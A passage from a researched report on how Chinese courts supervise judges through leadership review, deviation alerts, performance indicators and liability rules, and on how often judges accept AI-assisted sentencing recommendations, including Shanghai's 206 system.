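Many judges seem to avoid this route. According to figures Fan cites, courts had marked only about 2% of cases on their platforms as belonging to the four types that leaders supervise. He also cites another scholar's explanation that a marked case can't close on time without a leader's signature, which hurts the judge's closing rate. The 2% doesn't measure how many cases should have been marked, but it suggests why courts would want software to flag cases instead of waiting for judges to do it.

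### Leadership review since 2023

Leadership review now reaches well beyond those four types. Under guidance the SPC drew up around the end of 2023, courts divide cases into a group that leaders must review and a flexible group. In the flexible group, leaders review only a random sample and any drafts that judges submit voluntarily.

Fan studied how a court in a city he calls H divides the review of cases among its leaders. Division heads and their deputies review ordinary cases, which includes randomly checking at least 10% of the cases in the pool. Vice-presidents review the four types, difficult cases and those with serious disagreement about the law. The president reviews cases of major social importance and some that a higher court has sent back despite an earlier review. The 10% is the minimum share to be checked and doesn't measure how often leaders object.

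The leader reviewing a draft can ask for the file or a report from the judge, and may correct the wording but not change the result. A leader who disagrees can ask the judge to reconsider, or refer the case to the specialist meeting or the committee. But the platform sends drafts for review automatically, and a judgment can't be issued until the leader approves it. Fan describes this as a power of veto, firmer than the earlier supervision of the four types of cases.

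The SPC's guidance also lets a court put a type of case in the flexible group and exempt it from review if tools such as intelligent assistance already keep judgments in those cases consistent. If appeals, reversals or the case-to-filing ratio later turn out to be high, the court should move that type back. Agreeing with the software can therefore save both judges and leaders work, although no one has measured how much this affects judges' choices.

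Reviewers check drafts for legal mistakes, but they also consider consistency with other judgments, whether the order can be enforced, and the political and social effects of the result. The head of trial management at one court told Fan that young judges know the law well enough but lack a sense of how to see a case politically and socially, and that review was mainly meant to teach them this. That is one official's opinion, but it means a legally sound draft can still draw objections.

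### Must judges explain every rejection in writing?

Press coverage in 2022 included the much stronger claim that judges in China must consult AI in every case and explain in writing whenever they reject its recommendation. If that were true, every override would leave a record, and researchers could in principle count the overrides.

The SPC's published rules contradict the first part. The 2020 guidance requires a search only in the circumstances described above, and the 2022 opinions allow users to decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

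The coverage was based on a paper by engineers at the SPC's information centre, in the journal *Strategic Study of CAE*. In *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Chen quotes the centre's director, Xu Jianfeng, as writing that the system "now connects to the desk of every working judge". Chen also attributes to the SPC the statement that AI has a role in every verdict. Both official claims could be true even if judges had no duty to consult a recommendation, since a program that only fills in the parties' names also has a role in the verdict.

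The part about written explanations resembles several narrower duties. When a search is compulsory, the judge must record in the case file how they searched and how they used the results. If a party cites a guiding case, the court must state in its judgment whether it followed the case and why, but the judge can respond orally to other cases. Luo found that some courts also make judges justify deviations to their leaders, though he doesn't say whether this must be in writing.

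None of these duties covers every rejected recommendation. An individual court may well have a stricter rule, but no nationwide duty to explain each rejection in writing has been confirmed. Supreme People's Court Monitor notes that trial reports are confidential, so parties can't check the search record.

### What alerts can catch

There is a good case for some kind of alert. Defendants who commit similar crimes shouldn't get very different sentences because they drew different judges, and Wu Yuhao's figures suggest that this happens. Wu also cites earlier research by Bai Jianjun on fatal hit-and-run cases in which the driver was fully at fault. A statistical model predicted 1,036 days in prison, but some actual sentences were about 510 days and others about 1,530. Some of that difference may reflect facts outside the model, but a court would still want to know about it before adding two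 or three years to someone's sentence.

Alerts could also make corruption harder. If a judge takes a bribe for a light sentence, the system may flag the draft, and the warning brings in someone who wasn't bribed. However, a corrupt judge who understands the system can invent a confession or understate the defendant's role in the crime so that the light sentence looks normal. Outsiders can also pressure the leaders who review drafts. It is plausible that alerts reduce corruption, but none of these studies measures whether they have.

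Alerts probably help most with plain errors. If a judge types 63 months instead of 36, or forgets that the defendant has a previous conviction, a comparison with similar cases may reveal the mistake in seconds. The judge will usually agree with the correction and can make it quickly, so there is little reason to alert a division head as well.

### Telling a mistake from a justified exception

An alert shows only how far a draft is from the expected result. In the invented theft case, a 10-month sentence could reflect sympathy for a parent with a sick child, a typing error or a bribe, and the deviation would be −2.5 in all three. The software can distinguish them only if the relevant fact is in its data, and exceptional facts are rare in past cases.

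The share of alerts that identify real errors also depends on how common errors are relative to justified departures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 of a court's 1,000 drafts contain a sentencing error and 60 have unusual facts that justify a departure. If the system flags two-thirds of each group and no other drafts, it flags 20 errors and 40 justified departures. A leader who treats every flagged draft as a mistake would be wrong about 40 of the 60.

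Wu Yuhao defends measuring sentences against the average even when they are lawful. Sentencing guidelines allow judges to add 10% to 40% to a repeat offender's sentence. If crime has fallen and most judges now add about 10%, he argues, a judge who still adds 40% should add less, because judges' collective judgment reflects social conditions better than one person's view. The principle of equal treatment also gives the average some legal weight.

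This argument is reasonable when the judge has no particular reason for the 40%. It is much weaker when the judge has one, and it fails if most judges make the same mistake, because an alert would then flag the judge who got it right. Wu accepts some of these limits. He wants courts to publish the algorithm, tell judges that it is monitoring them, and let them object. He also wants supervisors to interview judges before drawing conclusions, and he points out that a panel member or a superior may have influenced a sentence attributed to the presiding judge in the data.

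Alerts can also narrow the range of acceptable results over time. If judges in the invented court revise enough drafts to reduce the standard deviation from 4 months to 3, the limit of 1.5 standard deviations falls from 6 months to 4.5. A sentence 5 months from the average, which used to pass, would then trigger a warning even though the law has not changed. A court could avoid this by fixing the limit in months or by excluding from the data any sentences that judges revised after an alert.

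In practice, whoever reads the judge's explanation has to recognise an exception, and that person is busy too. Civil judges in Anxian close an average of 407 cases a year. In a division of ten judges with that caseload, if four in ten drafts go to leadership review, roughly the national share, the division's leaders have to read more than six a day. They can probably spot an unusual number at that pace. Deciding whether the number is justified may mean reading the file, and it is quicker to ask the judge to move closer to the average.

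A court could test how well its alerts work by recording whether the judge revised the draft, what reason the judge gave and whether a higher court later upheld the result. It would also need to examine some drafts that passed without a warning. The platforms already store much of this information, but several court managers Fan interviewed said they often couldn't explain what the data they collected meant for a judge's handling of cases.

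## How do performance scores and personal liability weigh on the choice?

Chinese courts score both cases and judges, and a judge's score depends largely on how the judge's cases did. Fan describes this link in a study of trial management, using policy documents and interviews he held between October 2023 and July 2024. A judge who keeps an unusual draft may have to defend it to a division head once, but the judge's performance record lasts longer because appeals, complaints and slow cases all count in it at the end of the year.

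Courts assess cases in two ways. Reviewers reread closed files for errors, though in practice they usually check only a sample. The court also compiles statistics on its closed cases, which it can break down by division, team or judge. Court leaders go over the figures every month and hold bigger meetings each quarter and at the end of the year.

The results go into each judge's performance file, which helps decide promotion, bonuses, awards and whether the judge keeps a quota post. In its notice introducing the current indicators, the SPC told courts to connect the assessment of cases with the appraisal of people.

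The SPC also chooses the indicators. Under the system it adopted in 2011, each indicator had a weight, such as 15% for closing cases within the normal time limit. It tried out a new system in 2023 and applied it nationwide in 2024. The 2024 version replaces weights with acceptable ranges for many indicators, and by July 2024, 20 of its 26 indicators had one. In principle a range should reduce the pressure, since a court already inside it gains nothing by improving further. But some indicators, such as average closing time and cases closed per judge, don't correspond to any rule of procedure, and Fan thinks their purpose is to make courts compete.

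According to research Fan cites, some courts required judges to finish a set share of civil cases within a month. Others cut the legal time limit by a third for ordinary procedure, which would leave judges four months instead of six, and by half for summary procedure, which would leave them six weeks instead of three months.

### From one ratio to three personal targets

The case-to-filing ratio (案-件比) is the clearest example of a court's target becoming a target for individual judges. It divides the number of proceedings by the number of disputes. If a lender sues, the borrower appeals and the lender later applies for enforcement, one dispute has produced three proceedings. The SPC reasons that people want a court to settle their dispute in one go, so a low ratio suggests good work.

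Fan studied a basic court, in a city he calls Z, that set itself a target of 1.42 proceedings per dispute for 2023. The trial management office translated this into three rates it could calculate for each judge: the share of first-instance judgments that the parties accept without appealing, the rate of petitions for retrial, and the share of judgments that the losing side obeys without enforcement. Judges received a yearly target for each rate. Someone at the court confirmed the arrangement in an interview.

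The court's target was strict. Two extra appeals per 100 disputes would have raised its ratio from 1.42 to 1.44, which is above the target but still well within the range of 1.41 to 1.54 that the SPC set for the following year in its 2024 system.

Other courts use the ratio to pick out individual cases. Fan quotes court managers in Jiangxi who flag any dispute that has led to more than four proceedings and analyse it separately.

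A judge can influence these rates but not control them, because the losing party decides whether to appeal or pay. Fan objects that the evidence in a case should determine whether it needs further proceedings. A judge may overlook that evidence in order to meet a target.

It isn't obvious which way this pushes a judge who doubts a recommendation. If the judge awards a claimant less than courts gave in similar cases, the claimant has a ready argument for an appeal. Correcting a real mistake, on the other hand, may prevent one. A judge thinking only of the targets would care less about which result is right than about which party is more likely to appeal. (This is an inference from how the targets work. Fan didn't measure appeals after overrides.)

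One override also makes little difference to a judge's yearly appeal rate. According to the Supreme People's Court's 2026 work report, courts had about 1.84 million second-instance cases and 21.73 million first-instance cases in 2025, or about 8.5 second-instance cases for every 100 first-instance ones. At that rate, a judge who closes 400 cases a year would see about 34 appeals. One more would raise the judge's appeal rate from 8.5% to 8.75%, which few people would notice, but ten more would raise it to 11%. The targets therefore discourage repeated unpopular overrides much more than a single one.

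### What a missed target costs

In the court Fan studied, a judge who missed a target lost points in the annual appraisal and could not receive that year's honours. SPC rules allow heavier consequences for some appraisal results. A judge can lose the annual performance bonus, have the year not count towards promotion, or be removed from the quota and so lose the power to decide cases.

The usual penalty may be much smaller. One court manager told Fan that yearly income differed by about 1,000 yuan between judges who handled cases well and those who handled them badly, and said this was roughly equal to no incentive. Judges often took turns receiving honours, and promotion depended on too many other things. A second interviewee also described the pay differences as very small. A civil judge in Anxian closes 407 cases a year, so 1,000 yuan comes to less than 2.50 yuan per case. A judge seems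 unlikely to give up a well-founded override for that amount.

This evidence comes from Fan's interviews with court presidents, division heads and heads of trial management. They know the pay rules, but they also run the system and may underestimate how it feels to an ordinary judge. Losing an honour that everyone else gets in turn could be humiliating even if the judge loses no money. The 1,000 yuan figure is the usual gap at one court, so little can be inferred from it about the rare judge who loses a quota post.

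Scores matter more to court leaders. The same manager who mentioned the 1,000 yuan said that court presidents cared most about the indicators because their promotion was closely tied to them. Fan's study of court leaders' supervisory powers explains how this reaches judges. Higher courts and local Party and government bodies assess the court as a whole, and the result counts in the assessment of its leaders. Those leaders then turn broad duties, such as settling disputes and keeping the peace, into rates of appeal, reversal and petition for each judge. Even a judge with little to gain personally from a good score may therefore have to deal every day with a president whose promotion is tied to the court's scores.

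There is also evidence that courts change their behaviour to improve their figures. In July 2024, the SPC reported that 23 of its 26 indicators had improved on the year before and that the national averages for all 20 indicators with ranges fell within those ranges. One of Fan's interviewees said that courts had produced these data by controlling case filings in various ways. Another, who worked in trial management, said that judges were already chasing better figures and rankings.

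Earlier indicators had similar effects. In *人民法院改革取向的审视与思考* (2020), an essay on the direction of court reform, Gu Peidong described courts that complained of too many cases while raising their own case counts by splitting up disputes they could have heard together. The 2011 system gave a 7% weight to the share of first-instance cases with lay assessors, and that share rose year after year. Fan points out that the increase didn't show whether the assessors took any real part in the trials.

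So the pay figure doesn't mean that scores have no influence. It does make it unlikely that money is the main channel.

### Being watched without being told

Electronic case handling gives superiors another way to influence judges. In *被敞视的法官* (2024), an article on how digital systems affect judges' exercise of power, Fan argues that a judge's work used to have some natural privacy. A superior could read the finished judgment or a report on the case, but seldom saw how the judge had reached the result. Now the judge works on a platform that records each step, and a supervisor can watch the work at any time or review the record later. About 91% of new cases had an electronic file by 2021, according to official figures Fan cites.

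Local systems track different things. Fan describes a Shanghai system that compares a judge's work with set standards at 23 points. The intermediate court in Taizhou, Zhejiang province, has 60 risk indicators with red, yellow and blue warnings. On a platform called TMI, leaders can follow the indicators from the whole court down to a division, a team and a single judge, and the software marks teams and judges below target in different colours. Another court makes audio and video recordings of its panels' private deliberations. Most of these descriptions come from the courts' own publications and are official claims about what the systems can do.

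Judges can't see who is looking at their work. Fan compares this to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard in a central tower could see every inmate but no inmate could tell whether the guard was watching. The philosopher Michel Foucault used it to explain how people come to police themselves. Court officials speak of "silent management" (静默化管理), in which the system stays in the background and intervenes only when a judge breaks the standards or seems about to. A judge who wants to avoid attention therefore has a reason to stay close to the expected result, even without an order to do so.

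He Xin made a related argument in *From Hierarchical to Panoptic Control* (2023). In Fan's summary, He Xin observed that direct control by superiors had weakened as monitoring of judges from outside the court increased. Fan thinks this goes too far. Fan accepts that control now works partly through visibility but thinks this adds to the old hierarchy, and the return of leadership review in 2023 supports that view.

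Fan attributes the pressure on judges to the appraisal and liability rules they work under, rather than to being watched alone. His own interview evidence could weaken this argument somewhat. If a poor score costs a judge about 1,000 yuan, the fear of being seen to score poorly should also be limited, unless the judge worries more about reputation, promotion or an awkward conversation with the court president.

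The visibility argument is also an inference from the design of the systems. Fan didn't compare judges' decisions before and after a court introduced a dashboard. If courts introduced dashboards at different times, a researcher could check whether each court's sentences or awards moved closer to the average afterward. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of being watched from that of better information about similar cases.

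### Three tiers of liability

Fan divides judges' responsibility for their casework into three tiers.

The most serious tier is liability for unlawful adjudication (违法审判责任), which applies when a judge deliberately breaks the law, or when gross negligence leads to a wrong judgment with serious consequences. Liability for defects in quality (审判质量瑕疵责任) is the next tier down. It covers ordinary mistakes in drafting, procedure, fact-finding, citing the law or conduct, as long as they don't make the result wrong or justify reopening the case. The mildest tier is the annual appraisal, in which a judge can lose out without making a mistake, by doing worse than colleagues or missing a target.

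The first tier used to be broader because some local rules treated reversal on appeal as proof of error, whatever the judge had done. Scholars criticised this heavily. In its 2015 opinions on judicial responsibility (*关于完善人民法院司法责任制的若干意见*), the SPC made it a principle to consider both the judge's fault and conduct. Judges have the right to give independent views on facts and law, and nobody may hold them accountable for lawfully doing their job except on legal grounds and through legal procedures. The same opinions contain the slogan that those who hear a case should decide it and those who decide it should answer for it.

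The reform narrowed the most serious tier but added to the others. The SPC later introduced liability for defects, and the annual appraisal became more detailed. Fan sees this as a pattern in which courts tighten one form of control when they loosen another.

Judges are also responsible for the quality of their cases for life. An annual score can recover the following year, but a judgment can be reopened much later, which gives a judge a reason to be careful with a recommendation that looks wrong. The strength of that reason depends partly on how often old mistakes are discovered. In its 2026 work report, the SPC says that retrials cleared 39 wrongly convicted people in 2025, down from 116 in 2021. Courts concluded about 1.56 million criminal cases of all kinds in 2025. These figures suggest that a judge who follows a bad recommendation is unlikely to face a retrial over it, though they don't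 give an error rate, since the wrongful convictions came from earlier years and some mistakes are never discovered.

### When agreement gives cover

In his study of leaders' powers, Fan writes that keeping to existing standards is usually the best strategy for a self-interested judge because it saves time, helps with performance indicators and is the "safer way" to avoid blame.

In some places, guides set out what judges should examine in common types of case, according to a 2021 book on online case handling edited by Mao Ronghua. Courts can build these guides into the software that assists judges. According to a passage Fan quotes, the guides are also the standard for determining whether a judge has decided a case wrongly. Judges can cite a guide in their defence if they followed it, but have to explain why it doesn't fit the case if they didn't.

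Judges already turn to other people for this kind of protection. Fan suggests that when referral to the adjudication committee is optional, a panel may refer a case to spread or avoid liability. He quotes other researchers who say the committee can easily become a "black hole" of judicial responsibility.

The committee can take over a decision, which formally protects the judge. Software offers no such protection, because the SPC's rules on AI leave responsibility with the judge. If a drafting tool invents a fact and the judge signs the judgment, the mistake is legally the judge's own.

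In the invented theft case, the software missed the defendant's repayment of the victim. Suppose the judge accepts the suggested 20 months without checking, and a higher court later notices the repayment and cuts the sentence to 16 months. The judge was probably careless, but it would be hard to call this gross negligence when 200 similar cases supported the figure, so the top tier seems not to apply. The middle tier doesn't apply either, because it covers only mistakes that leave the result correct. Under these definitions, the most likely consequence is one more reversal in the judge's annual figures. A local court might well grade the mistake differently, but on this reading the responsibility that the SPC stresses most often has rather mild consequences when a judge trusts the software too much.

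A judge who sentences the same defendant to 10 months faces trouble much sooner, because the deviation alert goes off before the judgment is issued and a superior may ask questions the same week. If a higher court then raises the sentence, the judge gets the same reversal as in the first case and also appears to have ignored a warning. Liability therefore gives judges reasons both to follow the software and to check it, but the consequences of not checking it are slower to arrive and less certain.

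Fan proposes that courts stop counting reversals against judges in difficult cases. When the law is unclear, competent courts can reasonably disagree, and reversal is a normal part of the process. His proposal would help judges who have good reason to depart from similar cases, but also those who follow a poor recommendation in a difficult case, since a reversal would not count against them either.

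### What the SPC dropped and kept from 2024 to 2026

Chinese judicial bodies made two separate changes to their indicators around 2024, and they are easy to confuse.

The larger change was at the procuratorate, which is separate from the courts. Liu (2024) reported for Xinhua in November that the Supreme People's Procuratorate had stopped using its system of performance indicators and would no longer publish rankings of local offices. It said that some prosecutors had pursued good-looking data and high rankings instead of good casework, and that improper assessment was an important cause. The Supreme People's Procuratorate's *Annual Report on the Rule of Law in China released* (2025) confirms that it dropped the system. Caixin's *Why China's Judicial System Is Reforming Its Rigid Evaluation Criteria* (2025) links such changes to the national leadership's campaign, under way since 2024, to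 reduce formalities and the burden on grassroots institutions.

The courts went less far. *Bridging or Widening the Gap* (Bao, 2026), a master's thesis at Lund University, reports that the SPC's 2024 revision reduced the number of indicators and ended rankings between courts. The reasons included "mere data-ism" and "layer-by-layer intensification", where each level of the hierarchy sets a tougher target than the one above. The 1.42 target in Z would fit that description. Bao's account is a secondary source and the only evidence here that the rankings ended.

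Statements by the Supreme People's Court (SPC) support the idea of a shorter list. *SPC reviews judicial data for first three quarters* (2025), its account of an October 2025 meeting, reports that five indicators with benchmarks had exceeded expectations and seven were within reasonable ranges. That makes 12, compared with the 20 that had ranges in July 2024. If no other indicator fell outside its range, the SPC had dropped eight benchmarks in about 15 months, although it may still have been tracking some of those indicators without ranges.

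The Supreme People's Court (SPC) clearly kept the rates that matter most in Z. The October 2025 account mentions falls in the case-to-filing ratio and in the rates of appeals, petitions and reversals. In its March 2026 work report, the SPC presented falls of 0.07 in the ratio, 2.4 percentage points in the appeal rate and 0.6 points in the rate of retrial petitions as signs of better trials. *2025年全国法院审结一审民商事案件653.6万件* (Feng, 2026), a Xinhua report on commercial cases, covers a press conference where the SPC cited the same two rates as evidence that quality was improving.

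The SPC also still compares courts. In an appendix to the 2026 work report, it notes that regions that had tested the new national platform for more than six months had better appeal and retrial-petition rates than the national average. This gives a provincial court president a reason to watch both rates, even though it isn't a ranking.

The Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People’s Court overhauls judicial performance indicators* describes an earlier SPC decision, in December 2014, to cancel rankings and treat most targets as reference data only. Fan found courts competing over rankings again a decade later. A court president whose promotion depends on the figures has good reason to find out how other courts are doing, whether or not the SPC publishes rankings.

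Meanwhile, the SPC strengthened discipline. In January 2025 it set up its own Judges' Disciplinary Committee with Zhang Jun as chair, according to the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People’s Court Developments, December 2024-January 2025* (2025). For 2026, it plans to improve procedures for holding judicial staff responsible. The SPC also lists how it evaluates judicial fairness among its unsolved problems, so the indicators may well change again.

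### A model of the choice

A simple model can show how these pressures combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers and not a finding about Chinese judges.

Let p be the chance, in the judge's view, that the recommendation is wrong. B is what the judge gains by correcting it, including the satisfaction of getting the case right. C is the effort of departing from it, and R is the penalty if someone later rejects the departure. To begin with, suppose that superiors reject a departure only when the recommendation was right. The judge's expected gain from overriding is then:

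p × B − C − (1 − p) × R

Overriding pays when this is above zero, which means:

p > (C + R) ÷ (B + R)

If B is 10, the effort C is 1 and the penalty R is 0, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. A judge who sees a 12.5% chance of a mistake will therefore override the recommendation. If C rises to 3 and R to 5, the threshold becomes 8 ÷ 15, or about 53%, and the same judge will follow the recommendation unless the chance of a mistake is above that level.

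Lifelong responsibility weighs on the other side of the choice by adding L, the expected penalty for adopting a recommendation that turns out to be wrong. L increases the denominator to B + R + L and so lowers the threshold.

| Situation | B | C | R | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little effort, no penalty | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| More effort | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| Penalty for a rejected departure | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 40% |
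| More effort and a penalty | 10 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 53% |
| The same, with liability for adopted mistakes | 10 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 40% |

L is an expected penalty, so it depends on how often mistakes are discovered. If one mistake in ten leads to a penalty of 50, L is only 5. L would have to be 65, or 13 times the penalty for a rejected departure, to bring the threshold in the last row back down to 10%.

Superiors also make mistakes, especially when they read drafts in a hurry. Suppose they reject a share q of justified departures, and the judge gets the penalty and no benefit each time. If we ignore L, the threshold is the earlier one divided by 1 − q. If superiors wrongly reject a quarter of justified departures, the threshold rises from 53% to 71%. If they reject about 47% or more, it reaches 100%, and the judge never gains by overriding the software, even when certain that it is wrong.

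The effect on override rates can be large. Suppose a judge reviews 100 recommendations and thinks 70 have a 5% chance of being wrong, 20 have a 20% chance and 10 have a 60% chance. The judge overrides 30 of them with a threshold of 10%, but only 10 with a threshold of 53%, although the cases and the judge's opinion of them are the same. If the judge's estimates are accurate, the higher threshold leaves four more wrong recommendations in place and prevents 16 overrides of correct ones.

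That second number is a reason not to treat 10% as the ideal. The model counts only what the judge gains and loses, but a defendant also suffers when the judge overrides a good recommendation and imposes the wrong sentence. The model also treats checking a recommendation and changing it as one step. A 10% chance of a mistake is a good reason to reopen the file, but a court would want a higher threshold for changing the result.

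The true values are unknown, and they surely differ between a drunk-driving sentence and a construction dispute. Fan's interviewee suggests that for most judges, R is close to zero in monetary terms. If so, the extra effort still matters, because increasing C from 1 to 3 raises the threshold from 10% to 30% even without a penalty.

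## How often do judges and prosecutors depart from recommendations?

The best Chinese figures measure how often judges accept the sentences that prosecutors recommend, which is only a proxy for how often anyone overrides AI. In Shanghai, judges accepted about three-quarters of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors had prepared with AI. Nationally, judges accepted 97.5% of prosecutors' recommendations in guilty-plea cases in 2023. Prosecutors see the software's number before the judge does, and the only evidence of how they respond to it is Wu and Lin's fieldwork, which reports that they anchor on it.

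### What a court would need to record

To measure overriding directly, a court would have to record, in each case, the recommendation the judge saw, what the judge thought before seeing it, the final decision, and whether that decision was right. The last is the hardest to establish because most judgments never reach a higher court. Experienced judges would probably have to decide a sample of old cases again without seeing the recommendation.

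Whether any Chinese court has published a log like this is an open question. None of the findings below comes from one.

An example with invented numbers shows why all four items matter. A judge handles 1,000 cases with a suggested sentence and at first disagrees with the suggestion in 150. A later review finds that the software was wrong in 60 of those cases and the judge in the other 90. The judge ends up overriding the software in 50 cases, 30 where the software was wrong and 20 where it was right.

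The override rate is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%. But the judge gave way in 100 of the 150 disagreements, or 67%. In doing so, the judge dropped 30 of 60 justified objections, or 50%, and 70 mistaken ones, so giving way improved the results on balance. A court that recorded only the suggestion and the final sentence could calculate only the override rate.

### Shanghai's 206 system

The 206 system assists prosecutors and judges in criminal cases, from pretrial detention to sentencing. A prosecutor enters the details of a case, and the software finds similar cases, suggests whether to detain the suspect and predicts a sentence. Wu and Lin write that the software considers more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. According to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, courts use the 206 system and similar platforms to analyse facts,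 standardise checks on evidence and propose sentencing ranges.

The prediction can shape a case before it reaches a judge. A prosecutor may show a defendant a predicted sentence of three to five years, for example, and offer to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that the prosecutor is using it. Guo and Yang (2025) note in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* that Chinese law does not yet regulate judicial AI comprehensively.

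Wu and Lin (2025), in *Access to technology, access to justice*, studied how prosecutors and judges use the system, drawing on fieldwork and exclusive data from Shanghai's procuratorate. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it. Cases with AI assistance also took 23% less time to complete.

In their summary of the research, Wu and Lin don't give the number of cases, the period or the method they used to compare the two groups. The number of cases affects whether chance could explain the gap. With 100 recommendations in each group, the margin of error on the gap would be about 12.5 percentage points either way, so there might be no real difference. With 1,000 in each group, the margin would be about four points, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The larger number seems more plausible for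 a city of Shanghai's size, but that is a guess.

### Why 75.8% is not an acceptance rate for AI

The judges in these cases were responding to a prosecutor's recommendation, which may already have differed from the software's suggested sentence. If the software suggests 20 months, the prosecutor asks for 16 and the judge imposes 16, the data show an acceptance even though both departed from the software's suggestion.

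How much this matters depends on how often prosecutors change the number. Suppose they keep it in 90% of cases. If judges accept 75.8% of all recommendations, then between 65.8% and 75.8% of the software's numbers survive to the judgment, depending on which recommendations the judges turn down. If prosecutors keep the number in only half of cases, between 25.8% and 50% survive. The same acceptance rate is therefore compatible with people departing from the software in a quarter of cases or in three-quarters of them. (This ignores the odd case in which a judge rejects the prosecutor's number and happens to land back on the software's.)

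The two groups of cases may also differ in complexity. Suppose that judges accept 80% of recommendations in simple cases and 50% in complex ones, and that AI doesn't affect either rate. If simple cases make up 86% of the AI group and 52% of the other group, the acceptance rates would be exactly 75.8% and 65.6%. Prosecutors might well use the tool more in simple cases, where similar past cases are easy to find. That would also explain some of the 23% time saving.

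Another possibility is that the software makes prosecutors' recommendations better. Its numbers are based on past verdicts, so they should be close to what judges usually impose. If prosecutors used to request sentences that were too harsh and the software brings their requests closer to the local average, judges will accept more of them without becoming more deferential.

Judges may consult the same data as prosecutors. If a prosecutor and a judge have both looked at the average from the same 200 similar cases and agree on a sentence, they may not have reached it independently. An acceptance rate can't show how often this happens.

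### A law that favours acceptance

Most Chinese criminal cases now go through plea leniency (认罪认罚从宽), in which a defendant gets a lighter sentence for admitting the offence and accepting the punishment the prosecutor proposes. Wu and Lin put the share at 87%. China has encouraged confessions since its first criminal law in 1979, according to *Haste makes waste*, and the 2018 Criminal Procedure Law made plea leniency a basic principle.

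Under Article 201 of that law, courts should "generally adopt" the charge and sentence the prosecutor recommends in these cases. In *论废止认罪认罚案件量刑建议的"一般应当采纳"条款*, Sun Changyong (2024) argues for repealing this rule and lists its five exceptions: the defendant committed no crime or shouldn't bear criminal responsibility; they pleaded against their will; they deny the facts; they committed a different offence from the one charged; or something else may prevent a fair trial.

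A judge can depart from a recommended sentence only if it is clearly inappropriate, so a judge who would have chosen 18 months may have to accept 20. Under joint guidelines from 2019, the judge must first notify the prosecutor, who may change the recommendation. The judge decides alone only if the prosecutor refuses or the new recommendation is still clearly inappropriate.

In 2021 the Supreme People's Procuratorate told prosecutors that they should generally file a protest (抗诉), the prosecution's form of appeal, if a judge skips the notice. The SPC's criminal divisions took the opposite view in a commentary on a gambling case, saying that there was no procedural violation if the judge heard both sides on sentencing. Even if the SPC is right, a protest gives the judge a second-instance case to worry about. None of this applies when a judge ignores a recommendation from the court's own software,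 so judges may find it harder to depart from a prosecutor's recommendation than from a program's.

The national figure of 97.5% comes from the procuratorate and covers only plea-leniency cases. It is so far above the Shanghai rates that they probably measure different things. If 87% of cases involve plea leniency and judges accept 97.5% of recommendations in them, the overall acceptance rate would be about 85% even if judges rejected every recommendation in the remaining cases. That is still above 75.8%, so adding ordinary cases to the sample can't explain the gap at these rates. The Shanghai data may come from earlier years, or Wu and Lin may have used a stricter definition of acceptance.

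Lin and Li, in *Bindingness or Determinacy*, found evidence that article 201 does not explain the high national acceptance rate. They compared sentences in 32,916 drunk-driving judgments from before and after the 2018 law introduced the rule, and judges accepted recommendations at extremely high rates in both periods. Drunk driving is an unusually standardised offence, though, and the rule may matter more for robbery or fraud, where judges have more to disagree about.

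Even when defendants plead guilty, judges may often depart from prosecutors' recommendations. Sun Changyong cites American research on 130 doctors who pleaded guilty to illegal opioid sales. Federal judges adopted the prosecutor's recommendation only 42 times.

### Disagreements that never reach the record

Some judges settle their disagreements with prosecutors before the prosecutors make a formal recommendation. Sun Changyong concluded from more than five years of field research on plea leniency that most real bargaining over sentences took place between prosecutors and judges, not between prosecutors and defendants. A prosecutor clears the proposed sentence with the trial judge, then has the suspect sign the agreement. In court, the judge accepts a sentence they have already approved.

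This arrangement helps prosecutors, whose superiors had set strict requirements for the acceptance rate. *Conflict or cooperation* (2025) describes the same practice, based on more than 80 interviews with prosecutors and criminal judges, and links it to performance evaluations and demands for efficiency. These pressures lead the two sides to consult informally before trial so that judges accept the recommendations and cases finish sooner.

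The official acceptance rate may leave out a lot of disagreement. If a prosecutor proposes 24 months, the judge objects over the phone and they settle on 18, the statistics record that the judge accepted an 18-month recommendation. Anyone looking only at the file would conclude that the prosecutor had influenced the judge, when the judge had influenced the prosecutor. Something similar could happen in Shanghai if prosecutors first ask the judge to approve the software's number. The 75.8% figure would then count some overrides as acceptances.

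The pressure on prosecutors may have eased since Sun Changyong did his research. The procuratorate dropped its indicator system in late 2024, and 常 (2026) reports that its regular reviews of casework data changed as a result. But its leadership still treats those reviews as an important management tool, and prosecutors and judges who are used to settling sentences in advance may see no reason to stop.

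### Do judges anchor on the prosecutor's number?

Lin and Ma (2018) studied 520 sentences from a place they call K City in *Sentencing recommendations, anchoring effect and fairness in criminal justice*. They report that prosecutors' recommendations markedly influenced prison terms, fines and the length of probation. This influence could be weaker when the court changed the charge or the sentencing circumstances, or when the defendant had a lawyer.

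Anchoring is hard to prove from this study because it used real cases rather than an experiment. A prosecutor and a judge who read the same file about a serious robbery will both choose a long sentence, even if the judge never looks at the prosecutor's number. Statistical controls can remove some of this overlap, but only for facts that appear in the data. The link between recommendation and sentence was weaker when the court changed the charge. This fits anchoring, but it would also happen if the judge was sentencing a different offence.

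The finding about lawyers is more interesting because most defendants in plea-leniency cases don't have one. Sun Changyong writes that they usually get only a duty lawyer, who witnesses the signing of the agreement and rarely negotiates. If a defence lawyer gives the judge a competing number, or at least a reason to doubt the prosecutor's, then anchoring should be strongest in the cases that make up most of the criminal docket. (That is an inference from the two studies together.)

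Lin and Li also found that exact sentences, ranges and general recommendations influenced judges differently, after controlling for other factors. They suggest that prosecutors and judges gradually come to agree on the usual sentence for an offence, and that an exact number then acts as an anchor and leaves the judge less discretion. By 2023, 97.2% of prosecutors' recommendations were exact. Software that displays a single average might influence judges more than software that displays a range, though Lin and Li studied prosecutors, not software.

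### An experiment with harsher and lighter cases

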